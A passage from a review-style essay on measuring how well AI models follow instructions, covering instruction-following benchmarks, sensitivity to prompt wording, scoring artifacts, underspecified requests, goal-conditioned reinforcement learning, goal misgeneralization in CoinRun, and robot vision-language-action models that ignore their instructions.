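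| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.6% | 31.5% | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.4% | – | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3% | 25.6% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 26.2% | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 32B | – | 11.9% | 0.69 | 0.60 |

CSE and ComplexIF rank their three shared models in the same order, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first. When the models are ranked by per-constraint rate instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro stays first on ComplexIF but falls to last of the three on CSE, with 42.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is well ahead of Qwen3 32B on ComplexIF, but the two are nearly tied on LIFT-Bench.

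DeepSeek V4 Pro's results differ most between LIFT-Bench and CSE. It had the second-highest overall average of the 17 models on LIFT-Bench, but it satisfied 22.4% of constraints on CSE, the second-lowest rate of 15 models. It beat GPT-5.5 by 10 points on whole-document constraints in LIFT-Bench, but GPT-5.5 satisfied more than three times as many constraints on CSE.

One reason is how CSE extracts answers. Models must put the final answer between a pair of markers, and DeepSeek did so only 73% of the time. When the markers were missing, the programs checked the entire response, including any visible reasoning, which could easily break a limit on words or letters. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the markers in only 47% of its responses, which helps explain its low per-constraint rate. Leaving out the markers is itself a failure to follow an instruction, as Vasileva points out, but it is weak evidence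 of whether a model can follow the other constraints.

Missing markers are unlikely to explain all of DeepSeek's low score. Even if every response without markers had failed every constraint, and these responses had been spread evenly over the tasks, the rest would have averaged only about 31%.

The token limit probably mattered too. In Vasileva's planning experiment, DeepSeek did much better under the control condition, which had a larger limit and no planning prompt. It kept 88% of its per-constraint rate with each added constraint, up from 73%. At eight constraints, a model would keep 11% of its one-constraint rate at the lower figure and 40% at the higher one.

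The sampling method may have made this worse. Vasileva ran the models at temperature zero, so they always chose the most likely next token. When Xu and colleagues ran a different model, Qwen3.5 9B, at that setting with reasoning turned on, it fell into loops and used up its token limit on 73% of tasks. With the developer's recommended settings, this happened on 2.1%. DeepSeek was also a reasoning model and had a much smaller token limit, but nobody has shown that it looped in the same way.

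The two benchmarks also test different kinds of constraint. Many of CSE's tasks require exact counts, unusual sentence patterns or arithmetic, while LIFT-Bench mostly tests content, language and simple formatting. DeepSeek could be good at one kind and bad at the other. It doesn't seem to generally struggle with large numbers of constraints, since it scored at least 0.90 even on LIFT-Bench's densest sectioned tasks.

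DeepSeek may still be weak on CSE's kind of constraint once the technical problems are fixed. Testing this would require running it on both sets of constraints with the same token limit, recommended settings and a reliable way to extract the answer. Until then, its low CSE score is better evidence of how it performs under CSE's test conditions than of how steerable it is.

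## Sensitivity to how a task is worded

Most instruction-following benchmarks word each constraint in only one way, so their scores don't show how well a model would do if the user phrased the same request differently. A steerable system should give equivalent results for requests that mean the same thing, and different results when the meaning changes. For example, "Use at most 100 words" and "keep it to 100 words or fewer" should produce equally short summaries, while "use at least 200 words" should produce a longer one. Specification sensitivity is how much results change when only the wording or format changes.

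A model can easily pass a test of insensitivity to rewording, or a test of sensitivity to changes in meaning, if only one of them is used. For example, a model that writes the same paragraph for every prompt is insensitive to rewording. If a model's output changes whenever a comma does, it also changes whenever the meaning does, so the model passes any test that only checks whether the output changed.

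*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures both requirements in models that rate how well a caption fits an image. The invariance error is the average change in the rating when the caption is reworded. The positive rate is how often the correct caption gets a higher rating than one with the wrong object, colour or number. A model that gave every caption the same rating would have a perfect invariance error of zero but the worst possible positive rate, also zero. Random ratings would give a positive rate of about 50% and a large invariance error.

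Some language models have come close to ignoring their instructions. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments by Webson and Pavlick in which models learned tasks well even from misleading prompts. Such a model could look robust in a rewording test because its results depend little on what the prompt means.

### Mean, worst case and spread

The basic experiment holds the task, the model and the scoring rule fixed, and varies the wording, the format or the order of the prompt's parts. Researchers then report the mean score over all the wordings, the worst score, and the spread between the best and the worst. Suppose two models get these scores, in percent, on the same tasks with five wordings:

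| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Mean | Worst | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 78 | 82 | 79 | 81 | 80 | 78 | 4 |
| B | 92 | 55 | 85 | 89 | 79 | 80 | 55 | 37 |

A benchmark that used only wording 1 would put B ahead by 12 points, and one that used only wording 2 would put A ahead by 23. Someone who picked a wording at random would succeed 80% of the time with either model, but someone who always used wording 2 would fail 45% of the time with B. B is able to do most of the tasks it fails with wording 2, since it passes 92% of the same set of tasks with wording 1. A developer who can test several wordings and keep the best might reasonably prefer B.

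A's spread of 4 points may be due to chance. If the test has 100 tasks and each attempt has an independent 80% chance of success, five scores will differ by about 9 points from highest to lowest on average, even if the wording has no effect. The worst case and the spread also depend on how many wordings the researchers try, because an extra wording can lower the worst score and widen the spread but can't do the reverse. Both measures are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same set of wordings.

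### Formatting, and then IFEval++

The best-known early result concerns formatting. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed details such as separators and spacing in prompts that contained worked examples. The largest difference in accuracy between two formats was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. The problem persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning, and how well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another. The models are now old, and the typical difference was smaller than 76 points.

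In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested newer models with IFEval++, which turns each IFEval prompt into a group of ten. Each group contains the original, three rephrasings, three versions with an added compatible instruction, and three that change the constraint or the task. For example, "at least 400 words" might become "around 450 words", and the checking program changes to match. A model that ignored the new number could fail, so the benchmark tests whether models respond to changes in meaning as well as whether they handle changes in wording.

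The main score, reliable@10, is the share of groups in which a model passes all ten prompts. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts and had a reliable@10 of 78.4%, the best of 46 models. An old version of GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 61.6% of the original prompts and had a reliable@10 of 27.9%.

Part of this drop comes from requiring the model to pass all ten prompts. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time, even if the prompts were identical. Its actual score was higher, so its failures were concentrated in certain groups of prompts.

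Rephrasing also lowered performance less than the other changes did. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of groups, compared with 88.7% for the changed constraints or tasks and 86.5% for the extra instructions. Much of the overall drop therefore comes from requests that really are different or more demanding.

In a smaller test with Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many answers fail, even though any answer that met the first limit would also have met the second. The model evidently could write a short enough answer, but this trivial change in the request led it to write one that was too long.

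IFEval++ also gives some evidence that reliability across prompts measures more than accuracy. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th of 26 open models on the original prompts but seventh on reliable@10. Llama 3.3 70B scored 71.0% on reliable@10, compared with 57.1% for the equally large Llama 3.1 70B. When Dong and colleagues gave the small Qwen3-4B three attempts at each prompt and let a checker choose the best, it beat Llama 3.3 70B's single-attempt score. The small model could often satisfy all ten versions but didn't do so reliably on the first try.

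### The same word count in different words

The clearest recent evidence comes from Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They asked 100 short questions, required answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and changed only the sentence that stated the requirement. The table averages the results of eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5:

| Instruction | Answers with exactly N words |
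|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.2% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | 36.9% |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | 34.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 27.9% |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | 25.2% |
| Use no word count except N | 18.7% |

The mean is 32.0%, the worst case 18.7% and the spread 30.5 points. Random variation between runs can't explain the spread, because a separate run with the first instruction scored 49.5%, almost the same as before. Confusing language doesn't explain all of it either, because five people all read the first two instructions in the table as requiring exactly N words, yet the models' success rate differed by 12 points between the two.

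Negative wording doesn't always lower scores. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" scored 50.1%. Among nine of the models, moving the number to the end of an ordinary positive sentence lowered the score from 54.9% to 36.7%. No single wording works best for every kind of constraint. When the models had to use a keyword exactly once, an instruction that began with "avoid" led many of them to leave the word out. For output in JSON, a structured data format, the "avoid" version did best, scoring 20.6% against 13.1% for the positive version.

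Changes in wording also altered the ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain instruction and fifth with "Use no word count except N", while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. Of the model pairs with a clear order under both wordings, 24.1% reversed order.

Few users would write some of these sentences, and when the word count must be exact, an answer that is off by one word fails. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, six of the models scored 89.4% with the positive wording and 80.6% with the "avoid" wording. Zhan and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off, so it could not draft an answer and count the words first.

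More natural rewordings can have little effect on averages. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 decision questions with paraphrases that two other models had accepted as equivalent. It found no statistically reliable change in how often four recent models put protecting a particular subject first. Typing errors can do more damage than careful paraphrases. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard mistakes reduced GPT-5.4's average accuracy in thinking mode by 14.7 points, the largest such drop for any leading model in the study. On clean text, its thinking and standard modes were almost equally accurate.

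### The scoring objection

A reworded prompt may change how a model presents its answer without changing the answer itself. If a scoring program accepts only the letter "B" and the model writes out the text of option B, the program marks a correct answer wrong, so the experiment measures how rigid the program is.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that the scoring method explains much of the sensitivity in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer labels. They scored the answers first by conventional methods, such as comparing the probabilities of the options or extracting text by fixed rules, and then with a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

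On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005 when the judge replaced the conventional method. For four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The two methods gave similarly stable results on the mathematics benchmark, where the conventional program already recognised equivalent expressions, so a careful program can solve the problem without a judge.

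Extreme spreads are especially suspect. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports a spread of 0.916 for a small reasoning model on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. The model's worst accuracy was therefore at most 8.4%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. An inability to classify reviews wouldn't produce a score that low, so either the model was systematically reversing its answers or, more likely, the scorer failed to parse most of them.

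The objection doesn't explain all of the sensitivity to wording. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. The answers from all twelve templates got the same verdict on only 73% of questions, and on 52% of those from GPQA, a difficult science test. So the wording changed whether the answer was right on about a quarter of the questions, though the gains and losses mostly cancelled out in the average. Someone comparing two models can often ignore these changes, but they matter to anyone asking a single question. On difficult multiple-choice questions, some of them may be little more than one guess replacing another.

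Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found a similar pattern in four models. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the template and the example, and one template was rarely the best or the worst throughout. General advice on prompt writing can therefore help only to a limited extent, because a wording that helps with one question may hurt on the next. Sadrieh used training to nearly halve the variability in fully retrained models, with little loss of accuracy, by resolving conflicts between the changes that different wordings would make to a model's weights.

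Wording can also change what a model does before it answers, and better scoring won't fix that. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) asked six open models questions about molecules and gave them a program that could answer the questions. Qwen3-8B used the program correctly with four of five wordings of one question. With the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. When the researchers put the program's result in the prompt, the model answered correctly with all five wordings.

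For a typical pair of models, the accuracy gap varied with the wording by 17 points when the models had to decide whether to use the program, but by only 2 points when they received its result. This is good evidence of a steering problem, because the models could use the information almost perfectly once they had it. The effect also depended on the interface, and was no longer detectable with the models' built-in format for calling tools. For questions about graphs, by contrast, the scoring method mattered a great deal. Reading the answer from a marked line instead of the first token reduced the typical variation from 25 points to 5.

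A model used as a judge may also be sensitive to wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini chose the same response under two equivalent judging prompts on only seven of ten questions. That is a tiny sample, and choosing between two responses is harder than comparing an answer with a key. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers should measure a judge's sensitivity instead of assuming it is negligible. In Hua and colleagues' study, human markers largely agreed with the model judge, so judge error is unlikely to explain the main result.

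### Wording effects and random variation

Even with perfect scoring, answers to differently worded prompts may differ only because a model's answers vary from run to run. Repeating the identical prompt shows how much they vary. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) tested five versions of each of 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, running each version 30 times. For both models, the average similarity in meaning was between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, across rewordings as well as across repeats. On 13 of the 15 questions, GPT-5's answers to different versions were slightly more alike than its answers to the same version.

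In that study, rewording added no detectable variation beyond what the models showed without it, so the remaining differences should not be called a failure of steering. However, similarity scores are a coarse measure, because two long answers can be very similar overall and still disagree about one important fact.

Worst-case scores are especially easy to misread. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from three benchmarks in many ways and used a model to judge the answers by meaning. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wording of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It answered every version correctly for only 38.2% of the problems, and at least one version correctly for 99.2%.

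A small error rate can produce a gap that large. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of making a correct answer wrong, a model would answer all 18 rewordings of a problem correctly only 40% of the time. Thakur and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness, but a harmless change to the text can still turn a right answer wrong, or a wrong one right, when the model's options are nearly tied. The best-case score has the opposite bias because, like best-of-N, it counts lucky guesses as correct.

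Changing whitespace made 11.7% of correct answers wrong, while splitting a problem into a series of explicit questions made 48.9% wrong. The same kinds of rewriting tended to do the most harm across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. Purely random errors wouldn't produce that similarity, but bad rewrites would. Only another language model checked that each rewrite kept the same answer, so some of the most harmful rewrites may have changed the problem or made it unclear which question to answer.

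The evidence for a real weakness in steering is therefore strongest when a difference is much larger than the variation between repeats, people agree that the wordings mean the same thing, and the scoring doesn't depend on presentation. The word-count results for the first two instructions in the table come closest to meeting these conditions. The 76-point formatting result and the 61-point range for Phi-4 are much larger but weaker evidence.

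### When the request leaves something out

Rewording tests assume the prompt contains everything the model needs, but real requests often leave something out. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes an ambiguous request, which has more than one possible meaning, from an underspecified one, which is clear but omits information needed for the answer. In either case, a model can ask for clarification, state an assumption, or choose for the user without saying so.

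Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied this with three research agents, which search the web and write long reports. To learn what people leave out, they looked at 176 requests that three junior researchers had made more specific after an unsatisfactory answer. The first versions most often lacked a limit on scope, such as a place or period (45%), followed by precise terminology (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%).

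The researchers then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions. A model judge scored each report against the full original question, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results on one of the benchmarks, ResearchQA, with all three kinds of detail removed:

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Did neither | Score, full question | Score, details removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
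| GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.610 | 0.215 |
| DR Tulu 8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.791 | 0.294 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.840 | 0.334 |

Much of the drop was unavoidable, since no agent could know what the researchers had deleted. The scoring also gives no credit for asking the user a sensible question. But even if every GPT-5.4 response that asked a question scored zero, the model's other responses would have averaged only about 0.26. The agents could have told the user that something was missing, but they rarely did.

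Readers of the reports also had little reason to suspect a problem. On the two benchmarks where Wen and colleagues could check citations, sources supported the claims about as often as before. In one example, a question about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy no longer mentioned the operation. The agent wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

Stating an assumption didn't improve the scores. In three of the four conditions, reports that stated one lost more quality than reports that didn't mention a gap, perhaps because the agents noticed only the most serious gaps. A stated assumption can still help a user who reads and corrects it, but a test with a single response can't measure that benefit.

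Models that write code often fill in missing details with a default. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) had models write ten programs for each of a set of short Python tasks with missing details. Depending on the model and the version of the test, all ten programs behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks. On those tasks, running the model again would not show the user that it had filled a gap. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 52% of models' attempted answers to underspecified questions were wrong, and only 5.7% stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

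Agents can ask too many questions as well as too few. *LHAW* (2026) tested agents that could question a simulated user during long tasks. Among the trials in which agents asked questions, GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38%, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. The simulated user had instructions to supply any missing detail from the original prompt, but the agents still did worse than when they had the full prompt from the start.

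## Task-conditioned agents in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers often give the agent its goal as a separate input, which they can change, remove or contradict while everything else stays the same. In a chat, by contrast, the specification and the material to work on usually arrive in the same prompt, which makes it hard to tell which of them the model is responding to.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and reward. At each step, it observes a state s (such as its position in a maze), takes an action a, and receives a reward, a number set by the designers' scoring rule. Its policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusts the policy to increase that total.

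### Making the goal an input

An agent with the policy π(a | s) has one fixed purpose. If its reward came from reaching the north door of a building, nobody can tell it to go to the south door, because it has no input for such a request. The designers would have to change the reward and train it again. A task-conditioned policy takes the goal, g, as an additional input:

π(a | s, g)

The reward then depends on the goal too, and so does the value:

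V(s, g) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for goal g at each step, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Schaul and colleagues proposed this kind of value function in 2015, and much of the later work builds on it. They used a single neural network for all states and goals so that it could also estimate values for goals it was not trained on.

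Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, gets a reward of 1 when it arrives at its goal, and discounts future rewards by γ = 0.9 per step. From cell 2, it can reach cell 1 in one step and cell 5 in three. Under the best policy, V(2, 1) = 1 and V(2, 5) = 0.9² = 0.81. The best action from cell 2 is to go left if the goal is cell 1 and right if it is cell 5.

Accepting a goal as input doesn't by itself make an agent steerable, because training can produce a policy that hardly depends on g.

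### Hindsight relabelling

An untrained agent rarely reaches a particular goal by accident, so it may go a long time without any reward to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), by Andrychowicz and colleagues, introduced a way around this. It treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another. In the corridor, it would work like this:

1. The agent starts in cell 2 with cell 5 as its goal. It goes right, left and left, and ends in cell 1 without a reward.
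2. The training program stores each move along with the goal and the reward.
3. It copies the three moves and replaces the goal with cell 1, where the agent actually ended up.
4. It recalculates the rewards for the new goal.
5. The agent learns from both versions.

| Move | Reward with cell 5 as the goal | Reward with cell 1 as the goal |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 3 | 0 | 0 |
| From 3 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
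| From 2 to 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can learn from the relabelled copy that, when the goal is cell 1, going left is worth 1 from cell 2 and 0.9 from cell 3. *ARCHER* (2018) attributes the method's benefit to the resulting balance of successful and unsuccessful experience. *Advances in Experience Replay* (Tammineedi, Wan and Xu, 2018) describes the method as learning from failure.

The method needs a learning algorithm that can use experience gathered while the agent was pursuing a different goal. It also needs a program that checks which goals an outcome satisfies. This check is easy when the goal is a position in a corridor and much harder when it is an instruction such as "tidy the kitchen".

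Relabelling can also make the agent rely more on its goal. After many attempts, the data contain the same cell with several goals, some of which require going left and others right. A policy that ignored the goal would do badly on such data, whereas it could do just as well without the goal if every situation in the training data came with only one.

### Testing whether an agent uses its task input

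Researchers can test whether an agent uses its instruction by comparing its success when given the right instruction, a blank one and a mismatched one. A mismatched instruction asks for a different task that is also possible in the same situation.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of trials with the right instruction and 88% with a blank one. The instruction then adds two points to its score, and the robot gets the other 88 from what it sees. The 90% success rate is evidence of skill but almost no evidence about whether the robot follows instructions.

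The blank test can't settle that question alone, because an agent might do the usual task when told nothing and still follow an instruction when it gets one. These two hypothetical robots have the same results until the instruction changes:

| Robot | Right instruction | Blank instruction | Mismatched: does the new task | Mismatched: does the usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 88% | 3% | 86% |
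| B | 90% | 88% | 85% | 4% |

Robot B is steerable and has a sensible default. Robot A is not steerable, at least between these tasks.

An agent that never saw a blank instruction in training may also behave erratically when given one, even where the scene makes the task obvious. The resulting drop in success could be mistaken for evidence that the agent had been following the instruction's meaning.

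*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) points out that if k tasks share the same starting scene, a model that ignores language can succeed at most 1/k of the time. This limit is 10% with ten tasks per scene but 100% with only one, so a test with one task per scene can't detect a model that ignores its instructions.

### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed what can happen when two goals coincide throughout training. In their best-known example, an agent plays CoinRun, a simple platform game in which it avoids enemies and obstacles and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then placed it randomly, the agent still got through the levels competently but generally ran past the coin to the end.

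Under their definition, goal misgeneralization requires both a low reward in the new environment and behaviour that looks goal-directed. They compare two explanations of the observed sequence of states and actions, τ, one in which the system is an agent pursuing some reward and one in which it is a device without a goal. The failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the agent explanation makes the behaviour more probable on average, or p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). An agent that fell into the first pit would instead have failed to generalise its capability.

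The experiment shows that an agent's skills can carry over to a new situation when the intended goal does not. The training score couldn't reveal this problem because "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward on every training level.

CoinRun shows that an agent can be skilled and still pursue a goal its designers didn't intend, but it doesn't directly measure steerability. The agent has no task input, so no one could ask it for the coin, and the result doesn't show that it would disobey such a request. The designers specified the goal only through the training reward, which was compatible with both getting the coin and reaching the end of the level.

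The agent also collects many of the coins because they are often in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. This small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues calculated a similar baseline for an agent that couldn't see the coin. The agent they trained missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat.

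A little variety in training can make a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Other tasks need more variety. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the corner unless the cheese's position in training varied over quite a large area.

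More recent work suggests that goals from early training can persist. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve were trained on a single goal, such as a red cross, and the others on one goal and then another. After training, each agent chose between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

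The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the choices to give each object a score. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The training didn't require this consistency. After the second stage, agents kept some preference for features of their first goal, even when the second goal didn't share them. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could substantially change the final preferences.

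Shape usually influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. An agent's most recent training goal is therefore an incomplete guide to what it will do in a new situation. These agents were small networks in toy environments, and which features matter may vary with the setup.

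### Robots that receive instructions in words

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Most of these models learn by imitating demonstrations rather than from a reward, but their policy has the same form, π(a | s, g), with the instruction as g.

Researchers often test task-conditioned agents on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks in four groups called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Many models succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks apart from barely visible shifts in the objects' starting positions. A model can therefore score well by memorising what to do in each scene.

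*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with seven kinds of change, including new camera angles, lighting and wording. Rewording the instructions lowered success by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest drop. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the strongest models, fell from 97.1% to 81.5%. When Fei and colleagues removed the instructions altogether, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object tasks, so the relatively small drop from rewording doesn't show that the models understood many ways of phrasing a request.

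Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket with strings such as "xxx", and the robot made nearly the same movements. When they removed the dressing, the robot still reached for the spot where it had been. The models also failed when objects were too far from their usual positions, so LIBERO scores overstate skill as well as steerability. The CoinRun agent remained skilled when its environment changed, whereas these models often failed in both skill and steerability.

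*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the instruction contributes to success on each group of tasks. Removing the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 98.4% to 98.2% on the Object tasks and from 97.9% to 10.0% on the Goal tasks.

The design of the tasks explains the contrast. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, so the scene doesn't indicate which task to do, and a model without an instruction should succeed about one time in ten. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) also found 10% success on Goal and 100% on Object when instructions were unreadable. It reports that the model then defaults to one task, such as turning on the stove. Fei and colleagues found a significant drop only on the Long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the ten Goal tasks sharing one scene.

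*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* found that OpenVLA-OFT followed the instruction when that was the only clue to the task, and ignored it when the layout predicted the task. How steerable the model is depends on whether its training made the instruction necessary.

### When the instruction and the scene disagree

Fang and colleagues then gave models new instructions in familiar scenes, with tasks that were possible but had little or no training data there. The table gives averages over the four groups of tasks in each benchmark:

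| Model | Standard tasks, with instruction | Standard tasks, no instruction | New instruction: touched the requested object | New instruction: did the new task | New instruction: did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT scored within three points of one another on the standard tasks. When given a new instruction, π0 and π0.5 touched the requested object about six times as often as OpenVLA-OFT. This difference is some evidence that steerability is separate from capability, although scores on the standard tasks are near the maximum and may not reflect differences in skill.

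The blank test alone would have overstated how well π0 follows instructions. π0 lost 76 points without an instruction, far more than the others, yet it followed new instructions slightly less often than π0.5. It fell to 26.8% on the Object tasks, which OpenVLA-OFT could do from the scene alone, so an empty instruction may simply confuse π0. When *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something", a modified version of π0 succeeded on 96.2% of the Object tasks but only 5.4% of the Goal tasks.

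Real robots behave similarly. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (October 2026), Jiang, Cao and colleagues asked robots for a different object that was visible and within reach. FastWAM and LingBot-VA, in the table below, are world-action models, a newer type that also learns to predict how the scene will change.

| Model | Setting | Went for the requested object | Completed the requested task | Went for the usual object | Completed the usual task |
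|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The simulation results give some evidence that π0.5 could have done the new tasks. When it went for the requested object, it completed the task 88% of the time (11.5 out of 13.0), compared with 80% for the usual object. The simulated objects had all appeared in training. On the real robot, π0.5 finished only about half of its attempts on the requested object, so a lack of skill may explain part of the shortfall there.

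Fang and colleagues removed the usual object from a set of scenes and gave the same new instructions as before. Average success rose from 20% to 40%, and π0.5's rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Having fewer objects also makes a scene easier in other ways, but the models could evidently do many of the tasks they had failed.

The instruction also affects the models' internal processing more than their behaviour suggests. Jiang and colleagues could identify the requested object from the models' internal activations with a simple statistical test, and changing the instruction altered the movements the models were preparing. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success on the Object tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%. The models are therefore sensitive to their instructions but do not reliably follow them. In the terms of the rewording experiments, they respond too much to irrelevant changes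 in the text and too little to changes in meaning.

An agent's success also depends on which part of the instruction changes. Hou and Zhao wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes, and π0.5's success rate fell from 93.8% on the original tasks to 21.4% on the new ones. It succeeded in 29.3% of trials when the instruction named a different object to pick up, but failed all 260 trials when the instruction named a different place to put the object.

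*InstructMove* (2026) gives a somewhat better picture of π0.5, using scenes where the robot needs the text to choose among several actions. A valid description could direct the model to a new object, but the model often grasped something even when the instruction had no valid target. The text therefore influenced what it picked up more than whether it picked anything up.

### New goals without retraining

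If a model already represents the instruction but gives it too little weight, its users may be able to correct that without retraining. Fang and colleagues tried this by comparing the movement a model chooses with an instruction to the one it chooses without, and exaggerating the difference:

movement = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the movement without the instruction, a₁ is the movement with it, and ω sets the strength. With ω = 1, the model behaves as usual. If it would move 4 cm towards the usual object without an instruction and 3 cm with one, then with ω = 3 it would move only 1 cm.

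This raised the share of trials in which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5%, and its success rate from 13.2% to 16.8%. It changed none of the model's weights, so the gains came from better use of what the model had already learned. Using a separate model trained only on images to calculate a₀ raised the figures to 46.3% and 21.7%, but most attempts at the new tasks still failed.

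Training on more tasks has had mixed results. Hou and Zhao raised π0.5's success on a single new task from 3.75% to 90%, but a model can memorise one task without learning to follow instructions. When they trained it on five new tasks and one original task, success on the new tasks rose from 0% to 28%. With all the original tasks included, it reached only 4%. *APT* (2026), which pretrains the part of the model that produces movements, reports better generalisation to new instructions and 96.1% success on the original LIBERO tasks.

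There is little evidence here on whether larger networks improve instruction-following. Zhou and colleagues attribute π0.5's greater tolerance of moved objects to a larger architecture and more varied training data, but the two changed together, so their effects can't be separated. Coping with moved objects is also a matter of skill, so this result doesn't show that a larger network would follow instructions better.

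Newer models continue to do well on rewording tests. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 succeeded on 83.86% of LIBERO-Plus's reworded instructions. Without a comparison to blank or mismatched instructions, that figure can't show how much the model relied on the words. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained on images alone had a 44.6% success rate across 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a version that also had instructions. On a test like that, a model can get nearly the same score without reading the instructions.

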